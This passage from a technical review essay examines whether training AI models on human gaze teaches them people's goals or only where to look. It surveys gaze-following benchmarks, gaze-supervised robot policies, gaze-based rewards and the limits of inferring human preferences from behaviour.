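| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on VL4Gaze | 0.70 | 85% | 0.98 |

On the full test, training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on direction from 33% to 86% and cut its error in locating the gaze target by 76%. Its score for describing the object rose much less, from 0.56 to 0.64. That gain may be partly an artefact, because a larger Qwen model wrote the reference descriptions and judged the answers.

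When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained only to describe objects, it scored 0.60 on descriptions but got just 45% of directions right. The lack of training on direction questions explains some of its direction errors. Still, it seems that a model can often name what someone is looking at even if it is poor at identifying which way they are looking.

Newer models have done better. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far models' answers were from the true gaze direction in 1,000 GazeFollow photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by an average of 16 degrees and GPT-5.4 Thinking by 22, while a specialised model was off by 11. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving two worked examples cut Qwen3-VL-8B's error from 49 degrees to 31 on the full test. In July 2026, Ye and colleagues reported an average distance of 0.128 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on GazeFollow, still much worse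 than PaGE's 0.080. All of these general models now have successors, which may have narrowed the gap further.

General models are much closer to specialised ones at judging whether two people are looking at each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.88 and the specialised model 0.90. *Eyes on VLM* suggests that knowledge of social situations helps general models here. Two people deep in conversation, for example, are probably looking at each other, and a model could infer that without examining their eyes. The models do need the picture, though, because those given only the positions of the two heads did little better than chance.

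### Guessing from the scene

At a birthday party, someone who couldn't see any of the guests' faces would often be right to say that they were looking at the cake. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following*, tested how much specialised models depend on this kind of guess. They showed Qwen3-VL-32B each GazeFollow test photograph and asked it to draw boxes around up to four things that the person might be attending to:

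- an object in the person's hands
- somebody they were interacting with
- the target of their action
- whatever was at the centre of the event

In 3,179 of the 4,782 photographs, most of the human marks fell inside a box. A model that always chose the right box could therefore do well on 66% of the test, even if it ignored everyone's eyes.

All four existing gaze models in the study did worse when the person was looking at a less likely target. Gaze-LLE's average error in direction was 11 degrees when the target was a likely object and 21 degrees when it wasn't. In video, its average errors were 9 and 24 degrees. In some of its worst mistakes, it chose a prominent object in the opposite direction from the person's gaze.

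The less likely targets may also be harder for people to identify, and the study gives no human scores for the two groups. But the researchers also trained a version of Gaze-LLE to make more use of the person's head, by penalising predictions well away from the line of sight. This reduced the error by 15% for unlikely targets but only 5% for likely ones, so at least part of the original gap probably arose because the model made too little use of gaze.

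Pairs of photographs would make a stricter test. Suppose a woman holds a kettle over a mug in both photographs. In one she looks at the mug, and in the other she has moved only her eyes, to look at a plain window latch. A model that guesses from the scene will say "the mug" both times, so it will score nothing if it must get both right to earn a point. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by moving only the man's eyes, but the objects on his table were all about equally likely targets of his gaze, so their photographs test for reliance on head direction more than for guessing from the scene.

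### Following a pointing finger

Researchers use "pointing" to mean both locating something described in words and interpreting a person's gesture. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) tests the first skill by asking a model for the coordinates of what is described. Models can be very good at this. A small vision-language model that Zhang and colleagues used to locate named objects in their photographs made only 25 mistakes in 8,000. But most of the models they tested could hardly tell which of those objects a person was looking at.

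Understanding a person's pointing is harder. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses, whose own hand is visible. The wearer points at something and asks a question about it, such as "How do I use this?" Most of the pictures are simulated, so the researchers could calculate exactly what the finger is pointing at. For the rest, eight volunteers pointed at things in shops, homes, zoos and streets, and named each one aloud. The table gives the scores from April 2026.

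| | Simulated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on simulated pictures | 81% | 72% |
| Guessing | 31% | 29% |

Training on simulations clearly helped with real pictures, but it only brought Qwen3-VL-8B level with Gemini 3 Pro, which had no such training. The researchers examined 400 mistakes by these two models. Most often, the models either chose an object right next to the finger or ignored the gesture and chose something more noticeable. In one example, the user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one from the camera's position, and both models got it wrong.

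Pointing is also hard for robots to interpret, because a person across the room makes almost the same gesture for two objects that are close together. *GIVE* (2026) addresses this by detecting the person's hand and drawing a line on the robot's camera image that extends from the index finger, so the robot's model can follow it to the object. For video, *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) reports a method that beats open-source models by an average of 5.4% on questions about pointing.

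In these tests of smart glasses, users usually say what they want. Someone who points at the kettle and asks "Is this switched off?" has told the assistant what she wants to know, and she points only to show which object she means. If she pointed without speaking, the assistant would have to infer what she wanted.

### The object without the reason

A model that passed all of these tests would still have taken only the first two of the five steps from direction to preference, because the tests cover what people look at or point to, not why. Ye and colleagues found that PaGE, which learned only from people's gaze, can sometimes predict what a camera in a picture is filming, though they give only a few examples. A camera doesn't want anything, so PaGE can't be getting those answers by working out what somebody wants. The cue view would predict this result.

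Guessing from the scene may be closer to understanding intentions, because it relies on knowing what people do with cakes and kettles, as the prior in inverse planning does. But a model that relies on this guess over the person's actual gaze loses the evidence of the gaze when it matters most. If a woman pouring water suddenly looks at the socket behind the kettle, something may be wrong, but a model that expects her to look at the mug will miss it.

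Ye and colleagues suggest combining PaGE with a vision-language model, which could infer what the woman is doing from the gaze target PaGE identifies and what it has learned about kitchens. Researchers could then give the vision-language model a false gaze target, such as the socket, to test whether its answer depends on her gaze or only on the kitchen.

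## Does training on human gaze teach machines goals or only where to look?

PaGE works out what other people are looking at. Engineers who use attention supervision instead want to make a machine better at its own task, such as putting a cup on a plate. This training might teach the machine something about people's purposes, or only which part of the picture matters.

### From a glance to a loss

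For *GazeAct*, 20 people steered a robot through 40 tasks while watching its camera picture on a screen. Their gaze became training data in five steps:

1. An eye tracker records 300 times a second where the operator is looking on the picture.
2. Software puts a blurred spot at each gaze point and adds up the spots from a short stretch of time, which produces a heatmap.
3. The software divides the heatmap into the same patches that the robot's model uses and works out each patch's share of the heat. These shares are G, and they add up to one.
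4. The model takes in the picture and a written instruction, and distributes its own attention, S, over the same patches.
5. Training adjusts the model to make its movements more accurate and, at the same time, to reduce λ · D_KL(G ‖ S).

The mismatch is a sum over the patches:

D_KL(G ‖ S) = Σ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

Suppose the picture has only four patches, and the operator looked mostly at the kettle.

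| | Kettle | Mugs | Toaster | Window | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's gaze (G) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Model attends evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Model attends to the toaster | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.17 |
| Model after some training | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For the model that attends evenly, the sum is 0.7 ln 2.8 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45. The gaze term changes the model's score for each patch in proportion to λ(Gⱼ − Sⱼ), which is 0.45λ for the kettle and −0.15λ for each of the other patches.

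λ sets how much the gaze error counts toward the total error that training tries to reduce. If the error in the robot's movements is 0.2 and the gaze error is 0.45, a λ of 0.001 adds only 0.00045 to the total. A λ of 10 adds 4.5, so copying the operator's gaze can then reduce the total far more than moving correctly can.

Nothing in the formula represents why the operator looked, so the model can learn the reason only from the rest of the training data, such as the instruction or the operator's next action.

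### A warning from picture questions

Researchers had earlier tried something similar with models that answer questions about pictures. These models often rely on the wording of the question. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the picture. Such a model scores poorly on the VQA-CPv2 benchmark, where the common answers differ between the training and test questions. Researchers used two methods, HINT and SCR, to train models to rely on parts of the picture that people had marked or described as relevant, and accuracy on the benchmark rose by eight or nine percentage points.

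Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions the model had to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The irrelevant and random regions worked just as well, to within 0.3 points. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that all of this training helped by disrupting the models' habit of answering from the wording of the question. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to 76% or less, and HINT and SCR made the models worse on a benchmark where the common answers stay the same. The researchers then penalised the model for giving any answer at all on 1% of the training questions. This method reached 48.9% accuracy without any information from people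 about where to look.

Models trained on the relevant regions relied on relevant parts of the picture more than the other versions did, though still for only 30% of their correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. They had learned a little about where to look, but this wasn't why their scores had risen.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that tests of this kind are unfair to human guidance. In its experiments on another dataset, the model's input included all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions, because the object detector had missed or misidentified some of the objects in the rest. A model can't learn much from being directed to an object that is missing from its input. Human guidance might therefore achieve more with better input, but the original gains still can't be credited to it, since random regions produced them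 too.

A recent experiment with a much better model had a similar result. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted things and searched crowded pictures. A large AI model then wrote out a solution to each problem, tying every step to a point in the picture, and a smaller model learned from these solutions. Versions of the experiment differed in how the large model had to use people's fixations. The last column measures how well the smaller model's points predicted where people looked in new pictures, in bits per fixation. By the same measure, one group of people's fixations predict another group's at 1.97 bits.

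| How the solutions used gaze | Correct answers | Agreement with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Fixations as suggestions only | 65.3% | 0.84 |

Training on real fixations made the model's points agree with people's, but its answers were no better than when it was trained on fixations from the wrong trial. Requiring the model to explain every fixation hurt performance with either set of fixations. People often look back at something to avoid having to remember it, and a model with access to the whole image doesn't need to copy that habit.

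Using the fixations as suggestions improved accuracy by about one point over using no gaze. Sarch and colleagues then trained both versions further, rewarding them mainly for correct answers. Each reached 68.8%, so gaze training no longer improved accuracy. The gaze-trained version still agreed better with human gaze, and its statements about the picture matched the places it pointed to more reliably, which makes its reasoning easier to check.

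### Robots that attend where people look

A robot can benefit more from attending to the right place, because it has to put its gripper there. In *GazeAct*, attention supervision raised the average success rate on 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 100 attempts per task for each version of the robot. Every task improved, by between 3 points for hammering a nail and 25 for putting a cup on a plate. In half of the attempts, the researchers moved things, changed their appearance or added distracting objects. The gain was nearly as large in those attempts, so the robot hadn't just memorised where things were.

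The researchers also tried control targets and other values of λ on six of the tasks.

| What the robot's attention had to match | Success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.5% |
| Uniform map | 49.5% |
| Central map | 55.5% |
| Machine-predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Real gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |

The uniform and central maps made the robot perform worse, so where it attended did matter, and the improvement can't be the kind of side effect that Shrestha and colleagues found.

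Machine-predicted gaze produced a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 14 for real gaze. The predictor had learned from videos of other people doing other things, and it didn't use the robot's instruction. More than half of the gain from real gaze therefore came from general habits of looking, with no information about what this operator was trying to do. The remaining 6.3 points required recordings of people doing these tasks. If each figure is based on 100 attempts per task, the true advantage of real gaze over predicted gaze could be from about 1 to 11 points.

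The six tasks favoured real gaze, which raised success by 14 points on them and by less than 9 on the other twelve. But some of the "real" gaze data was estimated. Operators saw one camera view at a time, so the software estimated where their gaze would fall in the other views. In a sample of tasks, it failed for 20% to 30% of the wrist-camera views and used a central map instead, which probably made real gaze look less useful than it is.

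A stricter control would be a map marking the objects named in the instruction. An operator putting a cup on a plate looks at the cup and then at the plate, and a map of the two objects would capture much of that without any gaze data. If the map worked as well as real gaze, the robot would have learned from people only to attend to the objects it had been told to use.

The robot also did best when it copied human gaze only slightly. Even a λ of 0.01 erased the gain. One reason may be that the operators sometimes needed to look where the robot didn't, such as when checking the gripper's position.

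*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, which shares two authors with *GazeAct*, used no recorded gaze in training. Its targets came entirely from a gaze predictor, yet average success in four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. With λ at 10, success fell to 41.6%. The predicted maps were realistic, overlapping well with the gaze of people who watched the simulations. But without recorded gaze, the training could not have used gaze to pick up anyone's purpose in doing these tasks. The cue view easily explains the improvement, because people tend to look at certain kinds of places, and those places are useful for a robot to attend to.

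The same method did less well for Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), who in *Gaze Prompts* tried it with real gaze on six tasks for a two-armed robot. Average success rose only from 26.3% to 33.3%, and success fell on two of the tasks, from 42% to 20% for folding a towel and from 16% to 8% for clearing a table. A different approach raised the average to 56.0%. They drew a crosshair on the camera picture where the operator was looking, and when the robot worked alone, a small model used the picture and the instruction to predict where to draw it.

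Another experiment tested why the crosshair helped. The robot tried to catch a rolling ball 50 times under each of five conditions. It succeeded 14% of the time with no crosshair, 10% with a randomly placed one and 12% with one on the ball. Success rose to 38% when a simple formula was used to place the crosshair where the ball should be about half a second later, and to 52% when the crosshair marked predicted gaze. The difference between those last two rates could be due to chance. The crosshair helped mostly by showing where the ball was going, which a formula can predict without any information about what people want.

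### Ignoring the brake light

Engineers can also use gaze to show a machine what to ignore. A machine that learns by copying an expert may rely on something that merely accompanies the expert's actions, a problem called causal confusion. For example, a self-driving car might learn from pictures taken inside a car with a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on because the driver brakes, but the self-driving car may treat it as a reason to brake and learn to brake only when the light is on.

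Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *GABRIL* that a driver about to brake looks at the traffic light, not the dashboard. They penalised their network for differences between a map of the expert's gaze and a map of where the network was most active. They assumed that misleading features don't affect where experts look, but they acknowledge that this isn't always true, and a driver does sometimes check the dashboard.

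One test of the method added a misleading cue to 15 Atari games by displaying the player's previous action in the training images. With this cue present, the gaze-trained players scored on average 27.1% more than players trained by plain imitation. OREO, a rival method that hides objects at random and uses no gaze, gained 11.3%. Without the cue, both methods gained 13.0%, so gaze had an advantage over OREO only when the games included the misleading cue. In a driving simulator, gaze improved scores by about 8%, on both new and familiar routes.

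This is the best evidence that a machine can learn something about an expert's reasons from gaze, because gaze helps to separate what the expert was responding to from what happened to be there. But a driver looks at the same traffic light whether it is red or green, so the network has to learn from the driver's braking that red means stop. Gaze carries even less information about the purpose of the journey. A driver who pulls over to park and one who pulls over to let a friend out may look at the same stretch of kerb.

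### An intention one pixel wide

In GazeVLA, Li and colleagues represent an intention as a gaze target. The model first uses a picture and a written instruction to predict this target as a point in the picture. It then chooses the robot's movements based on the point, the picture, the instruction and the position of the robot's arms. It learned to do this from more than 150 million video frames of people using their hands, and then from a smaller set of demonstrations by people and robots.

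The gaze in this training data was not quite natural. Software removed rapid eye movements and merged nearby gaze points into stable targets. For the later demonstrations, the researchers asked people to move like robots and concentrate on the objects that mattered for the task. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but they also remove many of the looks that would distinguish a person's gaze from a list of objects to pick up.

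In one experiment, the robot had to put all the fruit on a table into a container. The researchers replaced the predicted point with points from other sources.

| Source of the point | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 65% |
| Live human gaze | 65% |
| Another AI model marking the relevant object | 50% |
| No point | 40% |
| Random points | 25% |

The robot clearly used the point, because when the researchers moved the point by hand to a different fruit, the robot picked up that fruit instead. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between 65% and 50% to timing, since people look at the next object before they have finished with the last one, while the other AI model only marked the right object. They may be right, but if each figure rests on 40 attempts, as in their main experiments, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The robot's model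 had also learned to work with points that resembled gaze, so any other kind of point, or none, would put it at a disadvantage.

A version trained without points from the beginning makes a fairer comparison. On a simpler task of picking up a fruit and putting it down, that version succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts and the full model in 39. This suggests the point helps, but there were too few attempts to be conclusive.

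The most informative result is that live human gaze did no better than the model's own prediction. The robot already had its instruction, so live gaze gave it no further information about what the person wanted, which is what should have made live gaze more useful.

### When the robot already has its instruction

Because GazeVLA computes its point from the picture and the instruction, the point can't add any information about what the person wants:

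I(goal; predicted point | picture, instruction) = 0

Here I is the information, in bits, that the point adds about the goal. The point can still be useful, just as underlining the important words in a letter helps someone who has to act on it. But if the robot puts the fruit in the container because it was instructed to, its success is not evidence that it inferred a goal from gaze. This also applies to the robots in *GazeAct*.

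Li and colleagues report that the robot's performance dropped sharply when the instruction named the fruit on the left but the point was on the fruit on the right. A person who heard "pass me the apple on the left" and saw the speaker glance to the right would still usually pass the apple on the left, because people know that a glance has many more possible causes than a request does.

Even so, a model trained this way does learn something about goals. Zhou and colleagues kept a scene the same and changed the instruction from stacking the red bowls to stacking the yellow ones. Without gaze training, the robot's attention hardly changed, and it succeeded 40% of the time with red and 36% with yellow. With the crosshair, its attention shifted much more between the two instructions, and it succeeded 84% and 60% of the time. The robot had learned where people look for a given goal, which is the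 likelihood in inverse planning.

An observer could use this knowledge in reverse, to infer a person's goal from where she looks. Suppose a model puts 0.5 of its attention on the kettle and 0.4 on the mugs when instructed to make tea, but 0.8 on the kettle and 0.05 on the mugs when instructed to check the switch. A woman looks at the kettle and then at the mugs. If her looks follow the model's attention, the probability of that sequence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if she is making tea and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 if she is checking the switch. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, she is now five times as likely to be making tea as checking the switch.

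So gaze training could supply one part of what the inference view requires. Somebody would still have to provide the possible goals and their priors, and the model's attention would have to match people's gaze closely. A close match may be hard to achieve in a robot that works best with a λ of 0.001.

Live gaze is more informative when the instruction is incomplete. *HEIR* (2026) describes a person asking a robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table. Without gaze, the robot picked up the wrong one, and with gaze, it could tell which one the person meant. *Gaze2Act* (2026) and *EDITH* (2026) also add a person's gaze to spoken or written instructions, because people often use their eyes to indicate something they leave out of their words. In these cases, the robot learns from gaze which object the person means, which it couldn't have learned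 from the words alone. But it already knows from the word "bring" what to do with the object.

### Rewards based on gaze

Gaze can also serve as feedback on what a machine says. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a vision-language model to describe an object in a photograph so that a listener could find it. Listeners start looking around before a description is finished, so Wright and Suhr trained a second model on nearly 17,000 recordings of listeners' gaze to predict where a listener would look after each word. They rewarded the first model according to these predictions, then tested it on human listeners.

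| What earned the reward | Words per description | Listeners found the object |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Each word that brought predicted gaze closer to the object | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| The same, but with a listener model that had no gaze data | 4.4 | 73.9% |
| Predicted gaze reaching the object at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| The listener model choosing the right object at the end (no gaze data) | 18.1 | 86.0% |
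| Descriptions written by people | 3.4 | 92.5% |

Gaze-based rewards made descriptions either much shorter or somewhat more successful, but no single version was best on both measures. Rewarding progress word by word cut descriptions to about four words even when the listener model had no gaze data, so most of the shortening came from that reward structure. Predicted gaze may have made the short descriptions slightly easier for people to understand. Rewarding the final result instead produced more successful descriptions.

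In the setting Wright and Suhr chose, gaze works well as feedback because the listener's goal is fixed in advance. She is trying to find the object, so once she looks at it, she has usually succeeded. But a woman looking at her kettle may not yet have achieved her goal.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added predicted eye movements, such as how long a reader would look at each word, to reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. With the best settings, one reward model's accuracy at picking the answer people preferred rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of answers and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. Guessing would score 50% on either set.

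Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not record any reader's eye movements either. A separate model predicted them from the text that the reward model was scoring, so they contained no new information about what any reader wanted. The predictions may have helped by making some property of the text, such as its reading difficulty, easier to use. The researchers compared their method only with the same reward model without the predictions. A good control would use predictions made from a different answer than the one being scored, to show whether their content mattered.

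### A test that separates goals from locations

In all the robot experiments above, the instruction supplied most of the goal. An experiment that separated goals from locations would have to leave the instruction out and keep the gaze target the same while the purpose changed. It could work like this:

1. Volunteers wearing eye trackers come into a kitchen with one of four private purposes: to make tea, to fill a hot-water bottle, to check that the kettle is off before going out, or to clear the worktop.
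2. The researchers cut each recording at a moment when the volunteer is looking at the kettle and hasn't yet reached for anything.
3. They match the recordings in pairs. Both volunteers look at the kettle for about the same time, but they have different purposes, and only the surroundings show which is which. One might be wearing a coat, for instance, while the other has put out some milk.
4. The machine receives the recording without any instruction. It has to say what the volunteer is looking at, and choose the most helpful thing to do next from a list that includes doing nothing.
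5. It scores a point for helpfulness only if it chooses correctly for both recordings in a pair.

A machine that responds only to the gaze target will choose the same action for both recordings in a pair and score zero. One that guesses at random among four actions will get both recordings right in one pair out of 16, on average.

The researchers would train several copies of the same model on the same videos of other people, without naming anyone's purpose. One copy would learn without gaze, one with real gaze, and the others with machine-predicted gaze, gaze from the wrong video, or a map of the object the person used next. The researchers would need about 350 pairs for each copy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, or fewer if every copy were given the same test.

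The cue view would gain support if training on real gaze improved the answers about what the volunteer is looking at but not the choice of how to help. If both improved, the researchers could test the inference view against the access view by repeating the experiment with a model that has learned much less about everyday life.

A model might also pass by using the coat and the milk and ignoring the volunteer's eyes. A second set of pairs would prevent this by showing the same room both times, and each volunteer would look last at the kettle. Before that, one volunteer would look at the mugs and the other at the front door. Only a model that uses these earlier looks could get both right, and the researchers could confirm this by swapping the two gaze records and checking whether the model's answers swap too.

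For developers, the most important comparison is between training on real gaze and training on maps of the next object a person uses. If models trained on the maps help people just as well, developers could make the maps from ordinary videos and wouldn't need eye trackers.

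## From a momentary goal to what a person wants

A machine that passed the kitchen test perfectly would be able to infer, whenever a woman looked at her kettle, whether she was making tea, filling a hot-water bottle or checking the switch, and help her. It may still not be able to infer what she wants when there is no current action to go by, such as when it orders her groceries or plans her week. Those tasks require information about her preferences.

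It could try to infer them from her goals over many days, but people often choose things for what they lead to. Suppose she takes fruit instead of cake nine days out of ten because she wants to fit into a dress for a wedding on Saturday. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to assign rewards that fit any such behaviour perfectly, which is to take the logarithm of how often she makes each choice. Fruit gets ln 0.9 = −0.11 and cake gets ln 0.1 = −2.30. These differ from her true rewards, r:

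r̂ = r + β × (expected value of what comes next) − (value of her present situation)

β is the weight she gives to the future. The score for fruit therefore includes the value of wearing the dress, and a machine that relied on it would keep bringing her fruit after the wedding. Watching her in other circumstances, such as the week after, would help to correct the mistake. If she always planned rationally, enough changes of circumstance would reveal what she wants. But people don't always plan rationally, and then even unlimited observation isn't enough.

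### Looking at the cake and taking the fruit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by dividing a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores outcomes by how much she wants them. A planner, p, turns the scores into behaviour, and contains all her good sense and all her mistakes. Her policy, π, is everything she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if:

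p(R) = π

The machine can observe π but not p or R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows π completely, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

Suppose she looks at a slice of cake and then takes some fruit, and would do the same every time. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | What a machine would give her to maximise her reward |
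|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what she wants most | 1 | −1 | Fruit |
| Takes what she wants least | −1 | 1 | Cake |
| Takes fruit whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

The anti-rational explanation works because two changes of sign cancel out. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). If she takes cake on her birthday, we only have to add to this explanation that she wants cake least on her birthday. More generally, for any reward function, some planner would produce her behaviour from it. So whatever the machine does for her, it can't rule out a reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

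Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the far-fetched explanations are simple. A program that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest, and a program that only reproduces her behaviour needs no reward function. But a sensible explanation has to describe her biases in detail.

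They prove that the far-fetched explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is more complicated. That informal argument is the weakest part of their case. People behave as they do partly because they want things, so the sensible explanation might be the shortest. Physicists could likewise replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet preferring simple explanations still seems to work for them. But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the version with both signs reversed would be almost as short.

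The proof applies to people as well as machines, yet people usually work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, for instance about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A language model has probably absorbed many of them from text, and would be unlikely to suggest that the woman hates everything she chooses. Engineers have more reason to worry about wrong explanations that a friend might find plausible.

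### What gaze adds

| Why she looked at the cake | Why she took the fruit | How a machine could help |
|---|---|---|
| It was the brightest thing on the table | She likes fruit better | Offer fruit |
| She would love some | She is trying to eat less sugar | Keep cake out of sight |
| She was afraid it contained nuts | The fruit was safe | Find out what is in the cake |
| She always looks over the whole table | She always takes fruit | Ask her what she would like |

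Tracking eye movements doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because eye movements are behaviour too. A person's policy then includes where she looks as well as what she takes, and all the far-fetched explanations can be extended to cover both. Gaze data can help choose among the plausible explanations, but only with an assumption about why people look at things.

Suppose the machine considers only the first two explanations in this table and assigns them equal probability. She looks at the cake for four seconds. If the machine assumes that 60% of tempted people look that long, compared with 20% of people who prefer fruit, the probability that she is tempted rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But people who are trying to resist something may avoid looking at it. If the machine instead assumes that only 10% of tempted people look that long, the probability falls to 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. A more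 accurate eye tracker wouldn't settle which conclusion is right.

Gaze reveals some of the information a person used. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she decides to match his bet. She may want his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will win. They point out that anyone who could read the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has.

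An eye tracker would show one of those steps, whether she studied her cards or Bob's face, but not what she concluded from what she saw. If she studied his face, that would be some evidence that she wanted to lose. But she might also have decided from his face that he was bluffing, and matched the bet to win.

Even a complete diagram of her brain might not be enough. *Learning human preferences*, a later post on the same problem, points out that somebody would still have to decide which parts of the diagram are beliefs and which are preferences, and that several labellings could fit. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, would narrow the options. The post leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate.

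### Temptation, fear and habit

Gaze research supports the assumptions that people usually look at an object just before they handle it, that they look for information their task requires, and that they look longer at things they are about to request. These assumptions help a machine predict a person's next act, but they don't imply that people like what they look at or will be glad afterwards that they got it.

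**Temptation.** A tempted person may want different things at different times. In a common model called hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that:

value = reward / (1 + days to wait)

Suppose cake is worth 6 to the woman when she eats it, and skipping it is worth 10 to her the next day. Three days beforehand, the cake is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and skipping it is worth 10/5 = 2, so she plans to have fruit. At the table, the cake is worth 6 and skipping it is worth only 10/2 = 5, so she wants the cake. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the similar example of someone who buys a gym membership and then prefers to go home.

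*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds this kind of inconsistency into a model that infers preferences. One simulated person doesn't foresee that she will want to stop when she nears a doughnut shop, while another does and takes a longer route to avoid it. A machine that assumed consistent planning might conclude that the second person dislikes doughnuts. It could make the same mistake about someone who keeps her eyes off the cake. The studies of tea-making and sandwich orders can't correct this mistake, because the people in them weren't trying to resist anything.

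People also look at things they want to get away from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, describes how a scuttling spider automatically draws a person's eyes and attention. A robot that fetched whatever its owner stared at would bring her the spider. To avoid this mistake, it would need to use her expression, her movements or some general knowledge about spiders.

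People's eyes move ahead of their hands most reliably in well-practised routines, which they may carry out without much thought about whether they want the result. So gaze may best predict a person's next action when the action reveals least about what they want.

People also have habits of attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers who differ in how much they attend to ice because some have driven mostly in North Dakota and others in southern California. A driver who crosses an icy patch may be willing to take the risk, or may not have considered the ice. Standard methods assume that she considered everything when planning, so they can mistake inattention for a preference.

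Banerjee and colleagues instead model a driver who plans with only some objects in mind. She is more likely to include an object if it matters for the plan, and she also has a bias towards or against noticing each kind of object. The researchers tried to recover these biases from the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers. This worked better for traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, than for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to consider parked cars even if biased against noticing them. The study didn't use human gaze. Adding it could help, since a driver who never looked at the ice probably didn't choose to risk it, though one who did look may still have failed to think about it.

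Other biases affect what people learn from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves that watching someone's choices can't always reveal such a bias. Suppose a café serves a good lunch 80% of the time, but a customer registers only half of the good lunches as good. In the paper's model, he chooses between cafés exactly as an unbiased customer would if this café's lunches were good 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two customers apart.

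Biechy and colleagues also showed that an observer who can intervene may be able to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If someone is confident that a café is good, the observer can arrange a run of bad lunches there. A biased customer will keep returning after an unbiased one would have stopped. Most people wouldn't want an assistant to manipulate their experiences like this to learn about them. Tracking their gaze might reveal the bias without intervening if it comes from not looking at the evidence, but not if they look at the evidence and explain it away.

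Random mistakes can be useful to an observer. If a woman always takes fruit, nobody can tell whether she would prefer cake or crisps when the fruit runs out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a machine assumes only that a person gradually learns to choose well, it can learn her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. It can learn more if it assumes that she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption is common in inverse planning, but temptation and fear can make it false.

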